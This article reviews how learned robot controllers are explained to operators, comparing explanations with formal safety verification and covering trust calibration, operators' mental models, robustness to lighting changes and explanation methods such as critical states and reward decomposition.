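# Explaining Learned Robot Controllers to Operators: Trust, Understanding and Formal Verification of Safety

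## What is a learned robot controller, and how does explaining it differ from verifying it?

A robot controller turns sensor readings into movement. Many times a second, it takes in an observation, such as a camera image or joint angles, and outputs an action, such as a speed for each wheel. Engineers often still write controllers by hand, as rules and equations, but increasingly they train them from data. The result, called a learned controller or policy, is a function that nobody wrote line by line and that the people supervising the robot cannot read.

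Some researchers have responded to this opacity by working on explanations, meaning information for a person about why a controller acts as it does or how it will act. Others work on formal verification, which means proving mathematically, usually by computer, that a model of the robot has a stated safety property in every state the proof covers. People offer both as reasons to trust a robot, so the two are easy to confuse.

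### How a controller is learned

A controller is a function π that maps an observation *o* to an action *a*. In *Can Pretrained Vision-Language Embeddings Alone Guide Robot Navigation?* (2025), for example, a wheeled robot has to drive to the coloured sphere that an instruction describes. A pretrained model condenses the camera image and the instruction into one list of numbers, and a plain neural network turns that list into two wheel-velocity commands. The commands move the robot, which changes the next image, so the controller, the robot and its surroundings form a closed loop. Unlike a program that labels photographs, the controller affects its own later inputs, so a small steering error at one step changes what the camera picks up at the next.

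One way to train such a function is imitation learning. A human or software expert does the task while a log stores each observation with the action the expert took. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, until its output is close to the expert's. *HyperVLA* (2025) gives the error as (â − a)², where *a* is the expert's action and *â* is the network's. If the expert set a wheel to 0.5 and the network outputs 0.3, the error is 0.04, and training shifts the weights slightly to reduce it.

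Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. An engineer writes a reward, the robot tries actions, and training adjusts the weights to increase the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, the sum of rewards over time, where the factor γ makes later rewards count for less. *Seeing the Bigger Picture* (2025) uses both imitation and reinforcement learning to train a controller for a robot arm, and its reward includes bonuses for subgoals such as grasping an object. *LeRobot* (2026) points out that with imitation, engineers don't have to design a reward, and the risk that comes with letting a real robot explore is reduced.

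Both procedures produce a long table of weights rather than a written rule. No single weight means "slow down near people", because the network's behaviour near people depends on many weights acting together. By contrast, *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) analyses a hand-written controller that lets the robot speed up only if the gap to the nearest obstacle exceeds the distance it needs to stop. An engineer can read that one-line condition, dispute it and change it. Checking a learned controller's training error is no substitute for reading such a rule, because a low error shows only that the network matches the expert in the recorded situations. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) lists poor performance in situations unlike the training data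 among the well-known weaknesses of learned controllers, along with their lack of interpretability.

Learned controllers vary widely in size and scope. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) order control methods from fixed, rule-based motion, through networks that do one job on one machine, to broadly pretrained models that engineers can adapt to many jobs. The wheel-velocity network above falls in the middle of this range. Closer to the broad end are vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Engineers usually make one by taking a model already trained on images and text and training it further on robot demonstrations, as *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen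 assessed 324 broadly pretrained models against 149 criteria for industrial use, with a language model making most of the individual judgements and experts checking its reliability. Even the best-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria.

### Operators, engineers and certifiers

The international vocabulary standard for robotics (ISO, 2021) defines the operator as the person designated to "start, monitor and stop the intended operation". It distinguishes the operator from the task programmer, who prepares the robot's program. Operators in this sense include the supervisor of a factory cell, the safety driver in a test car, the remote supervisor of a delivery fleet, and the surgeon at a robotic console. All of them can halt the robot or take over, but they often have very little time to do so.

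Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, describes a typical case in which an unmanned ground vehicle has to leave a road network while a pursuer hunts it. The operator does not know in detail how the vehicle makes decisions, but can question it, switch it between an "aggressive" and a "conservative" stance, and approve or reject its plan. An explanation is useful to the operator if it helps with one of those choices.

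An engineer hunting a fault wants to know which input caused a swerve, and can spend a week finding out. A certifier, who decides whether the robot may enter service, needs evidence about the whole of its intended use, including situations that have not come up yet. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws similar distinctions for language software, separating explanations used to debug a model, to support legal or health-critical guarantees, and to help a user judge whether an output is likely to be correct. These distinctions also apply to robots. A map of the pixels that influenced the controller might help the engineer but be useless to a safety driver with half a second to act.

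### One robot, two statements

Take a mobile robot that drives straight towards a person at speed *v*. It needs 0.2 seconds to react and can then brake at 2 m/s². While it reacts it covers 0.2*v* metres. Braking takes *v*/2 seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/4 metres. The total stopping distance is therefore

0.2*v* + *v*²/4 metres,

or 0.45 m at 1 m/s and 1.17 m at 1.8 m/s. An 80 per cent rise in speed makes the distance 2.6 times as long.

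The formula is a simple case of the one in Mitsch and colleagues, who also allow for a robot that is still speeding up during the reaction time, which the running example leaves out. If this robot were accelerating at 1 m/s² during those 0.2 seconds, it would need 0.58 m to stop from a starting speed of 1 m/s. The controller has to start braking early enough, but the distance needed does not depend on how the controller works inside.

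Now consider two statements about the robot.

- "It slowed because a person was 0.8 m ahead."
- "From every permitted starting state it stops before reaching the person."

The first explains one action, and the same explanation would be equally true whether the robot stopped in time or hit the person. If the robot was moving at 1 m/s when it began to react, it stopped with 35 cm to spare. If it was moving at 1.8 m/s, it travelled 0.36 m while reacting, had 0.44 m left for braking, and hit the person at about 1.2 m/s.

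The second statement is a safety property, a precise claim about what must never happen that someone can prove or refute. Manganaris and colleagues give the general form as a claim that, for all starting states in some set, the controller running in its environment produces only trajectories that meet the specification. The set has to be limited, because no controller can stop in time a robot that starts 1 m from a person at 1.8 m/s. The permitted states here are therefore those where the gap exceeds 0.2*v* + *v*²/4. A proof has to cover all of these states, of which there are infinitely many, but a single counterexample refutes the claim. Engineers search for counterexamples, a practice known as falsification, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Mitsch's group stresses that test drives and simulations can likewise reveal faults but never show that none remain.

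Someone also has to define "reaching the person." So far the person has stood still, and a robot that never hits a stationary obstacle has what Mitsch and his co-authors call static safety. At 1 m/s the robot takes 0.7 seconds to stop, and a person approaching at 1 m/s covers another 0.7 m in that time, so the necessary gap grows from 0.45 m to 1.15 m. For moving obstacles they use passive safety, which means no contact while the robot is moving, given a known top speed for the obstacle. A person who walks into the stopped robot does not violate it. The definition is explicit, so readers can dispute it, and some will find it too lenient because the robot can stop where a collision is already unavoidable. The paper also proves a stricter property.

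A proof also applies to a model of the robot, which may differ from the real robot. If a wet floor halves the braking to 1 m/s², the stopping distance at 1 m/s becomes 0.70 m. A robot that starts at that speed 0.5 m from an obstacle, inside the set that the proof permits, then collides with it even though the mathematics is correct.

Israelsen groups interpretability, verification and certification together as "assurances", because all of them help a user to trust a machine and use it appropriately. This seems right as a description of their effect on the operator, since news of a proof can change a person's trust just as a good explanation can. But his definition includes any property or behaviour of the machine that raises or lowers trust, even a soothing voice. It therefore classifies things by their effect on the user, which doesn't determine whether the robot stops in time.

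Verification does not replace explanation either. A proof that the robot always stops in time does not help the operator work out why it has halted in an empty aisle, or whether it is about to move again.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished controller, and plays no part in the controller's decisions. Other controllers are interpretable by design, which means their decisions pass through parts that a person can read. For example, a robot's network might first output "person, 0.8 m", and a short written rule might then compute the speed from those two items alone, so anyone could inspect the information that set the speed. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) traces the distinction to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, and adds that post-hoc methods in particular risk producing reasons that sound right but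 miss what drove the output.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe that risk by distinguishing plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model actually reached its output. A fairly direct check for the robot is to edit the person out of the image in which it slowed, leave everything else unchanged and run the controller again. If it still slows, perhaps because the floor changes colour at that spot and the expert in the demonstrations always slowed there, then "because a person was 0.8 m ahead" was plausible but not faithful. An operator who believed it would expect the robot to brake for a person in the next aisle, where the floor is all one colour and the robot might not brake.

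Nobody can tell just by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the system reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for its output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the more plausible-looking explanations accompany the correct outputs, but every explanation would be false. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that a claim of interpretability by design needs testing like any other. They think perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, and would rather measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, than pass or fail it.

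The warning applies well to vision-language-action models that look interpretable by design because they write out their reasoning before acting. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) set a strict standard for this interpretability. If "lane keeping" is overwritten with "turn right" in the text, the planned path must turn right. Their preliminary study had already given them reason to doubt that the written reasoning was closely tied to the driving. On 200 samples, they compared a driving model before and after further training by reinforcement learning, and an annotator judged whether the written reasoning fitted the scene. The further training often improved the predicted path even where the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse.

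Studies that do edit the reasoning text appear to disagree about the same model, a robot-arm controller called DeepThinkVLA. In an example from *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), the model's text wrongly stated that the arm was grasping a packet of cream cheese, and correcting the text changed the action very little. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports a large effect. The experimenters corrupted the instruction in a simulated task, which lowered the success rate, and then replaced the model's reasoning with the text it produces when the instruction is intact. That replacement alone raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points.

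The two results may be compatible. The second paper found that corrupted reasoning did most of its damage in tasks where only language specifies the goal, such as which object to fetch. The camera image shows whether a gripper is holding something, so the network may not have needed the sentence. The first result is an illustration and doesn't show how often this happens. But if this reading is right, operators have a problem, because the camera image also shows whether there is a person ahead, and the robot may not rely on the sentence "there is a person ahead" either.

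### Trust and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose terms much of the later work uses, defines trust as an attitude, namely a person's expectation that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow from trust, but an operator can trust a system and still not rely on it, for instance because there is no time to switch it on. Trustworthiness is a property of the robot, such as whether it stops within 1.17 m from 1.8 m/s, and does not depend on how anyone feels about it.

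They use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do, so calibrated trust is high where the robot is reliable and low where it is not. They describe failures from both too much trust and too little. In a case of overreliance, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

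Trust that is about right on average can still be of little use. Lee and See define resolution as how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity as whether trust attaches to particular functions and modes or to the machine as a whole. If an operator feels equally comfortable with the robot at 1 m/s and at 1.8 m/s when a person stands 1 m away, their trust has poor resolution in a situation where the difference matters.

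*Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (Sanneman and Shah, 2020) argues that explanations should aim to align trust with the robot's real capabilities, and that raising trust is good only if the robot deserves more of it. One of its sample explanations is that a factory robot can lift parts of up to 10 kg but cannot sense whether a person is in its workspace. This explanation succeeds if workers who hear it trust the robot less near people, as they should.

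The explanation also doesn't change the robot, whose stopping distance at 1.8 m/s is still 1.17 m. A good explanation might change what the operator does when the robot is moving at that speed toward a person 2 m ahead and shows no sign of braking. If the stop button acts with the same 0.2-second delay, the operator has a little under half a second to press it.

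## What must an operator understand about what a robot has learned and how robust it is?

To press the stop button within half a second, the operator has to suspect that the robot won't brake before there is any sign of it. Knowing how the robot usually behaves is not enough for that. An operator can know four different things about a learned controller:

- what the robot will do next
- what it is responding to when it does so
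- in which situations it will fail
- how far conditions can change before it fails, which is its robustness

All four are part of the operator's mental model, the idea of the robot that they use to predict what it will do. A person can learn to predict the robot's next move well just by watching, but they may not learn the rest that way.

### Picking parts when the light changes

Suppose a supervisor has watched a robot arm pick parts from a tray for a week and can now predict nearly every movement. If half the ceiling lights then fail, the supervisor does not know whether the arm will keep working, because the lighting never varied during that week.

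*Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (Cowling, 2026) tested four controllers that had learned from the same 50 demonstrations to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. Each controller made ten attempts at about 520 lux, roughly the light in a bright office, and ten more at about 45 lux. Together, they succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in dim light.

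Nobody knows how these controllers would respond to dark images, because they never received any, although anyone standing in the room would have concluded that they cope well with the dark. The images from the front camera were only 3 per cent darker on average, and those from the wrist camera 19 per cent darker, most likely because both cameras adjusted their exposure automatically. If a technician later set the cameras to a fixed exposure, the controllers might receive dark images for the first time, with unknown results. The experiment is also too small for Cowling to exclude a drop of 10 percentage points.

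Other tests suggest that robustness to light depends heavily on the task. *Ego Guidance* (2026) tested a vision-language-action model called π0.5 under dimmed white light plus a coloured light that cycled 1.5 times a second. Its success rate fell from 9 in 10 on both tasks to 7 in 10 for moving a cucumber and 5 in 10 for handing over a flower. In simulation, *RoboLab* (2026) found success rates of 90 to 100 per cent on two basic tasks, even when light intensity varied 500-fold.

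Robustness to one change is also weak evidence of robustness to another. In *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026), cutting the light from about 300 to 27 lux lowered a controller's success rate only from 98 to 92 per cent, and all the extra failures came from one of the five tasks. When the camera was rotated by about 13 degrees instead, the success rate was 22 per cent. A person would notice the dimmer light at once but might never notice that the camera had moved. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) reports that, in simulation, two controllers that did well in familiar conditions failed every attempt at five tasks once two objects had swapped places.

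Operators can also predict an action correctly and be wrong about its cause. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes an arm that fails to grasp a black bowl and then carries its empty gripper along the usual route to the plate. An operator might correctly expect the arm to move to the plate, but think it does so because it is holding the bowl. That operator would wrongly expect the arm to stop and try again after a missed grasp. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, warns that controllers can come to depend on irrelevant visual cues, like the floor colour in the previous section. An operator who knows about such a cue can predict failures in untested conditions.

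### Testing a mental model with predictions

The most direct test of an operator's mental model is to have the operator make a prediction and check it. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counted how many participants correctly predicted the path of a trained software agent. Of those given no explanation, 75 per cent were right in one episode and 70 per cent in the next, but only 55 per cent were right in both.

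The same method can also test the other kinds of knowledge. To test whether operators know what the arm responds to, an experimenter can change one thing, such as the colour of the tray, and ask what the arm will do. The experimenter can test knowledge of failures by asking before each pick whether it will succeed, and knowledge of robustness by asking at what light level the success rate would drop below, say, 90 per cent.

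Marking that last answer requires knowing the true level, which takes many attempts to measure. Cowling calculates that a test with ten attempts in each condition would detect a fall in the success rate from 70 to 40 per cent only about 12 per cent of the time. An operator who watches ten picks in dim light has no better chance of noticing it. Cowling also accidentally ran one controller twice in similar dim light, ten minutes apart. It succeeded 7 times out of 10 both times, but the two runs gave the same result at only 6 of the 10 ball positions, about as many as would be expected by chance. An operator who memorised the three positions where the first run failed would have learned little about where the controller tends to fail.

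Prediction scores can also mislead when the robot usually succeeds. If it succeeds 95 per cent of the time, someone who always predicts success will be right 95 per cent of the time without understanding the robot, so predictions need a separate score for the cases where it fails.

### Reliance and the timing of takeovers

The most important outcome is whether the operator steps in at the right times. The table below uses invented counts for 200 picks by the robot arm.

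| | Operator relies on the robot | Operator intervenes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot would have been right | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Robot would have been wrong | 14 | 26 | 40 |

The operator let through 14 of the robot's 40 errors, so the rate of overreliance is 35 per cent. The operator also interrupted 16 of the robot's 160 good picks, so the rate of needless intervention is 10 per cent.

Overall, the operator made the right decision in 170 of 200 cases, or 85 per cent. That is only five points more than an operator would score by never touching the button and letting every error through. A fairer comparison is with someone who intervenes equally often, 42 times in 200, but at random. That person would on average let 79 per cent of the errors through and interrupt 21 per cent of the good picks, so the operator in the table knows something about when the robot fails. Separate tables for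 bright and dim light would show whether that knowledge still holds when the lighting changes.

Filling in such a table is hard on a real robot, because once the operator has intervened, nobody sees what the robot would have done. Simulation makes it easier. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots over about 2,000 runs, and each action was judged against fully trained controllers. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections by this measure. An operator can therefore correctly notice a problem and still choose an action that is no better than the robot's.

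The table also doesn't show when the operator intervened. The operator of the mobile robot in the previous section had a little under half a second to press the button. Presses at 0.4 and 0.6 seconds both count as interventions, but the second is too late, so a study of takeovers should also record how long before the last useful moment the operator acted.

The evidence on what prompts people to take over is not very reassuring. Participants in *Q-OIL* tended to intervene when the robot's progress stalled. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people relied mainly on visible signs such as the robot stopping, slowing down or returning to places it had already explored. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices waited for such clear signs, and one participant gave the robot a certain amount of time to recover before stepping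 in.

These habits are sensible when a robot is exploring a building, where a stall wastes time but hurts nobody. But some failures don't involve a stall, such as a robot driving at a person or an arm carrying an empty gripper to a plate. An operator who is good at spotting stalls could do well in all of these studies and still miss failures that look like normal operation.

### Why ratings of trust and satisfaction don't measure understanding

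Many researchers measure none of this and instead ask people for their opinions. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises studies of learned agents for commonly favouring participants' own ratings of how comprehensible or preferable an explanation is. Trust is an attitude, so a questionnaire is a reasonable way to measure it. But a person can give the same rating whether their beliefs about the robot are true or false.

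In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) built a four-legged robot guide dog that led people along a hallway while a language model explained its movements in phrases of about eight words, such as a warning about a chair on the left. Of the 12 participants, two were blind or visually impaired and ten were sighted people wearing eye masks. Each participant tried three versions of the explanations, which differed in content and frequency, on each of two routes. After each of the six walks, they rated their trust in the robot and their satisfaction with its explanations. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.949, where 1 is the maximum.

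Young and her co-authors infer that better explanations are critical for increasing trust. The correlation between trust and satisfaction is weak evidence for that, because participants filled in both scales straight after the same walk, and anyone who enjoyed it may have scored everything higher. It is no evidence about understanding, because nobody tested whether participants could predict the next turn or tell when an explanation was wrong. The two versions that included route information sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there, and one of them received the highest average ratings for both trust and satisfaction. The robot also failed to detect walls and support beams, and some participants had minor collisions with them.

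Ratings can change when people notice errors, and one sighted participant became less satisfied after the robot's words did not match its movements. The two blind or visually impaired participants said they trusted the robot more because it spoke definitely, and one remarked that "it wasn't guessing". But a language model can sound definite about a turn ahead even when there is none.

The same gap appears outside robotics. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found that when people were taught about a social security decision, their satisfaction was only weakly related to their test scores. They reported satisfaction even with placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content.

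*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) shows that people can give higher ratings to explanations that are less helpful when the AI is wrong. Participants looked at photographs of meals alongside a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients, and was right 75 per cent of the time. Explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. When 102 people had to make the judgement themselves, those who saw explanations mostly preferred and trusted the version with the ingredient list. Yet when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48 per cent of the time with the ingredient list and 63 per cent with the similar meals.

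Prediction tests can also fail to show which explanations help people catch errors. In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision instead of making their own. They were right 64 per cent of the time with either kind of explanation, so the test did not reveal that one kind was better for catching errors. Buçinca and her co-authors think this is because a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while people with a decision to make can ignore it and accept the AI's answer. A robot supervisor with other work to do can also ignore it. Judging photographs of food is very different from stopping a robot, but I see no reason why time pressure would make people study explanations more closely.

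Sanneman and Shah recommend pairing any trust questionnaire with a measure of behaviour, such as how often people rely on the robot. That seems like the minimum, and reliance should be reported separately for when the robot was right and when it was wrong.

### What people infer from a success rate

Developers of robot foundation models, which are broadly trained controllers meant to handle many tasks, usually report a success rate for each task. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, studied what non-experts make of this number. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11. Each participant considered 16 household tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, taken from published evaluations of real robots. For each task they saw a still image and some combination of four pieces of information:

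- the robot's estimated success rate on the task
- its most likely way of failing
- its real success rate on a similar task
- a real failure on that similar task

They rated their confidence and comfort, and then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing.

People interpreted the success rate broadly as experts would, and higher rates made them more confident and more comfortable. Descriptions of failures made them feel better informed but no more comfortable, which seems right, since it isn't reassuring to learn that a robot may drop a pan lid.

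Their predictions were less impressive. Only the estimated success rate improved them significantly, and people who had it were right 61.9 per cent of the time. Always predicting success would have been right about 66 per cent of the time, because the researchers chose each video at random according to the task's real success rate, and these rates averaged 66 per cent. Predicting success only when the estimate was above half would have been right about 76 per cent of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because nobody asked them for a yes or no. The researchers counted agreement with "I am confident" as a prediction of success and any other answer, even a neutral one, as a prediction of failure.

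The estimates were also better than a robot could be expected to produce, because they were simply the recorded results. Even these results often came from only five attempts. Four successes in five attempts is a rate of 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38 to 96 per cent.

When Sheidlower and colleagues asked people what else would help, they most often asked for more of the same information. People also wanted to know how strong and dexterous the robot was, how fast it worked, how bad a failure could be, whether it could recover, and how it performed in different surroundings. Another 14 people, who watched a real arm put soup cans on a shelf in a university lobby, had more concrete worries; one was concerned about a can falling on a ceramic tile floor.

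Several of these requests concern where the robot fails and how robust it is, which a single success rate doesn't show. Sanneman and Shah make a related point about a vehicle trained mostly on highways. An overall figure, such as the distance driven between failures, gives the user a starting expectation for unfamiliar settings, but the user also needs to know that the vehicle drives worse in cities.

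### When retraining makes a correct mental model wrong

If the supervisor of the picking arm eventually learns where it fails, that knowledge applies to one version of the controller. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a doctor who learns over a year that she can trust an AI system's advice about elderly patients. An update can make the system more accurate overall but introduce errors in its advice about elderly patients, which she no longer checks.

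This could happen with the arm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Out of 50 picks in bright light and 50 in dim light, the old controller fails once in bright light and 15 times in dim light. The supervisor has learned this pattern, so they closely watch only the dim picks, catching every failure there but missing the one in bright light. Engineers then retrain the controller with more demonstrations in dim light, and it now fails five times in bright light and twice in dim light. Total failures fall from 16 to 7, but the supervisor, still watching only the dim picks, now misses five instead of one. Retraining can make the controller worse in bright light because it adjusts the same weights that produced the good behaviour there. The 2019 paper proposes adding a term to the training objective that discourages updates of this kind, which may reduce accuracy somewhat.

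The alternative is to help people notice what has changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this with 280 people and a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the system proposed a new controller that fitted their corrections. Most participants saw the old and new controllers side by side and chose which to keep, after a warning that updates can make the agent worse.

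One group saw the two controllers compared on the board they had just corrected. When the new controller was worse on average across 18 boards, this group chose correctly only 42.0 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Another group saw the comparison on the board where the two controllers' scores differed most, and chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time. The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen.

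The replay on the familiar board helped people judge whether the agent had improved on that board. But a supervisor who asks for a fix in dim light and then sees a demonstration in dim light is in much the same position as the group that did worse than chance. A more useful demonstration would include the bright-light picks that the new controller gets wrong, which engineers can show only if they have first compared both versions in bright light.

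## How can a learned controller be explained to its operator?

One way to explain a controller is to replay well-chosen examples of its behaviour. Other methods describe its behaviour in a sentence, show how it compared its options, or produce written reasons while it acts. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that influenced an action, and concept-wrapper networks translate a finished controller's internal activity into phrases such as "stopped car ahead". Nearly all these methods are post-hoc, meaning they explain a controller that has already been trained. Some help the operator predict the next action, others help the operator understand its cause or anticipate where the robot will fail, and very few cover robustness.

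### Asking the robot when it brakes

An operator might want to ask a mobile robot, "When do you brake?" *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes software that answers such questions. The software logs the robot's states and actions and builds a model of its behaviour from them. A programmer writes a list of yes-or-no tests, each with a phrase attached, such as "a person is within 2 m". When the operator asks about braking, the software collects every state in the model where the robot brakes, turns each into a row of yes-or-no answers, and looks for a short logical description that fits those rows and no others.

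Suppose there are three tests: whether a person is within 2 m, whether the robot is moving faster than 1 m/s, and whether it is carrying a load. That makes eight combinations, and the log shows the robot braking in three of them:

- person near, fast, loaded
- person near, fast, empty
- person near, slow, loaded

The robot doesn't brake when it is slow and empty, or when nobody is near. The three cases in which it does brake reduce to "person near, and either fast or loaded", so the operator gets the sentence "I brake when a person is within 2 m and I am either moving faster than 1 m/s or carrying a load." An operator who reads this can predict the robot's next action, and can also object that a slow, empty robot should brake for people too.

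Hayes and Shah demonstrated their method on hand-written rules and on controllers trained by reinforcement learning, including neural networks. It works on all of these because it uses only the controller's behaviour, not its weights, so the description can be no better than the log. If the robot had never been slow and loaded near a person, "person near and fast" would fit the log just as well, and the operator could not tell which description was right.

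The other limitation is that the description can only include conditions on the list of tests. The robot in the first section might slow because the floor changes colour, but the description can't include that if nobody wrote a test for floor colour. If people in the log always happened to stand where the colour changes, "I brake when a person is near" would match every recorded case but give the wrong cause.

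### Descriptions that include time

A sentence about when the robot brakes covers single moments. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about how behaviour unfolds, and it adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. One such statement about the mobile robot is:

always (person within 2 m → speed reaches zero within 1.5 seconds)

A program can infer statements like this from logged runs. It fills in templates, such as "always A" or "A until B", with tests from a list, checks each resulting formula against the log, and gives priority to short ones that fit. Kim, Muise and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations*, search for a formula that holds in one set of runs and fails in another. The supervisor whose picking arm has just been updated could use this method to compare runs from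 the two versions. The program might return "the old controller never moved to the basket with an empty gripper", and the supervisor would then know to watch for this failure in the new one.

An inferred formula is easy to misread because it can look exactly like a safety property. It summarises the logged runs and proves nothing about others. Even if the formula held in all 200 logged runs, and future runs came from the same conditions, the true violation rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5 per cent.

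### Showing only the moments that matter

An operator who watches a robot all day mostly sees moments when its actions matter little. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) selects the moments when the robot's actions matter a lot and shows them to people.

To find them, they use a function Q(s, a), which predicts the total future reward if the robot takes action *a* in state *s*. Some kinds of reinforcement learning train this function alongside the controller. A state is critical if

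max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t,

where the maximum and the average run over all possible actions and *t* is a threshold that the designer sets. In a critical state, in other words, acting at random would be much worse than taking the best action. The table applies the formula to a car with three actions, using invented values.

| Situation | Left | Straight | Right | Average | Best minus average |
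|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 9 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 8 | −10 | −4 | −2 | 10 |
| Crash is unavoidable | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |

With a threshold of 5, only the situation with the braking car is critical. The unavoidable crash doesn't qualify because every action is equally bad, even though a passenger would surely want to know about it.

Q is learned, so its values can be wrong. If the car has never learned that pedestrians matter, Q will be similar for every action near a pedestrian, and the formula will not count that state as critical. Huang and colleagues hope that users will notice such gaps. In their example, a self-driving car's critical states include a pedestrian on a crosswalk but no pedestrians elsewhere, so an attentive passenger gets ready to take over when someone crosses the road away from a crosswalk.

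People may not be very good at spotting a controller's flaws from a set of its critical states. An online study of 72 people used the video game Pong and hand-built sets of critical states, some with a deliberate error. Participants who saw the controller make a wrong move trusted it significantly less than those who saw a faultless set. When the set left out an important state, trust did not fall significantly, and participants showed only a weak tendency to take control more often. An omission is harder to notice than a mistake, but an operator who wants to know where the robot will fail needs to notice both.

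The main study used two neural networks that steered a simulated car past slower traffic on a highway. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once per 700 time steps. The other had trained for 3,000 iterations, crashed about once per 640 time steps, and failed in a few simple situations that the first handled. For each network, the researchers recorded 10,000 time steps, kept the most critical 10 per cent, sorted them into ten groups of similar states, and took the most critical state from each.

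Sixty people saw either these ten critical states, random states, or one minute of ordinary driving. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in various traffic situations. People who had seen the critical states rated themselves significantly more likely to take over from the worse network than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no significant difference. People who had seen the critical states also gave the better network higher trust ratings, but this difference was not significant.

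This is fairly good evidence that critical states help people tell two controllers apart when their crash rates are close, but weaker evidence that people will take over at the right moments. The analysis pooled seven critical situations, so it doesn't show that people took over in the ones the worse network gets wrong. Seeing critical states also made people less inclined to take over from either network, including the one that failed in simple traffic. And the participants answered a questionnaire, which is much easier than taking the wheel of a moving car.

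The method also depends on how the controller learned. Huang's team used a form of training that rewards the network for acting randomly when the choice makes little difference, so a strong preference for one action indicates that the choice matters. Controllers trained by imitation usually have no Q. For those, the team offers another definition, which selects states where the controller's choice of action is least random, but they found the version with Q more reliable.

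### Splitting the reward and changing the scene

Q can also be used to explain a single choice. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) splits the reward into parts with readable names and learns a separate prediction for each. The controller adds up the predictions for each action and picks the action with the highest total. The operator sees the prediction for each part as a bar on a chart.

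With invented numbers, the mobile robot approaching a person might have these predictions:

| Action | Progress | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 6 | −9 | −3 |
| Slow down | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot slows down because slowing has the highest total, 1. The bars also show that slowing beats stopping only because its 4 points for progress outweigh its collision penalty of 3. A supervisor might be alarmed that the robot accepts any collision penalty in return for progress, which the explanation "I slowed because a person was near" would not reveal.

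These numbers determine the action, so the explanation is faithful, but it doesn't identify what in the camera image produced the −3, and the −3 may be too optimistic. Engineers also have to plan for this kind of explanation before training, and they can't apply it to a controller that learned by imitation without a reward. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars on 124 people, using an agent in a simple strategy game. Only the people who saw the bars together with saliency maps understood the agent significantly better than a group given no explanations.

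A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the controller's action. To find one, a program changes the input, runs the controller again, and looks for the smallest change that leads to a different action. For the robot that slowed with a person 0.8 m ahead, the program might move the person back in steps of 10 cm until the robot no longer slows. If that happens at 1.6 m, the operator reads "It would have kept its speed if the person had been 1.6 m away."

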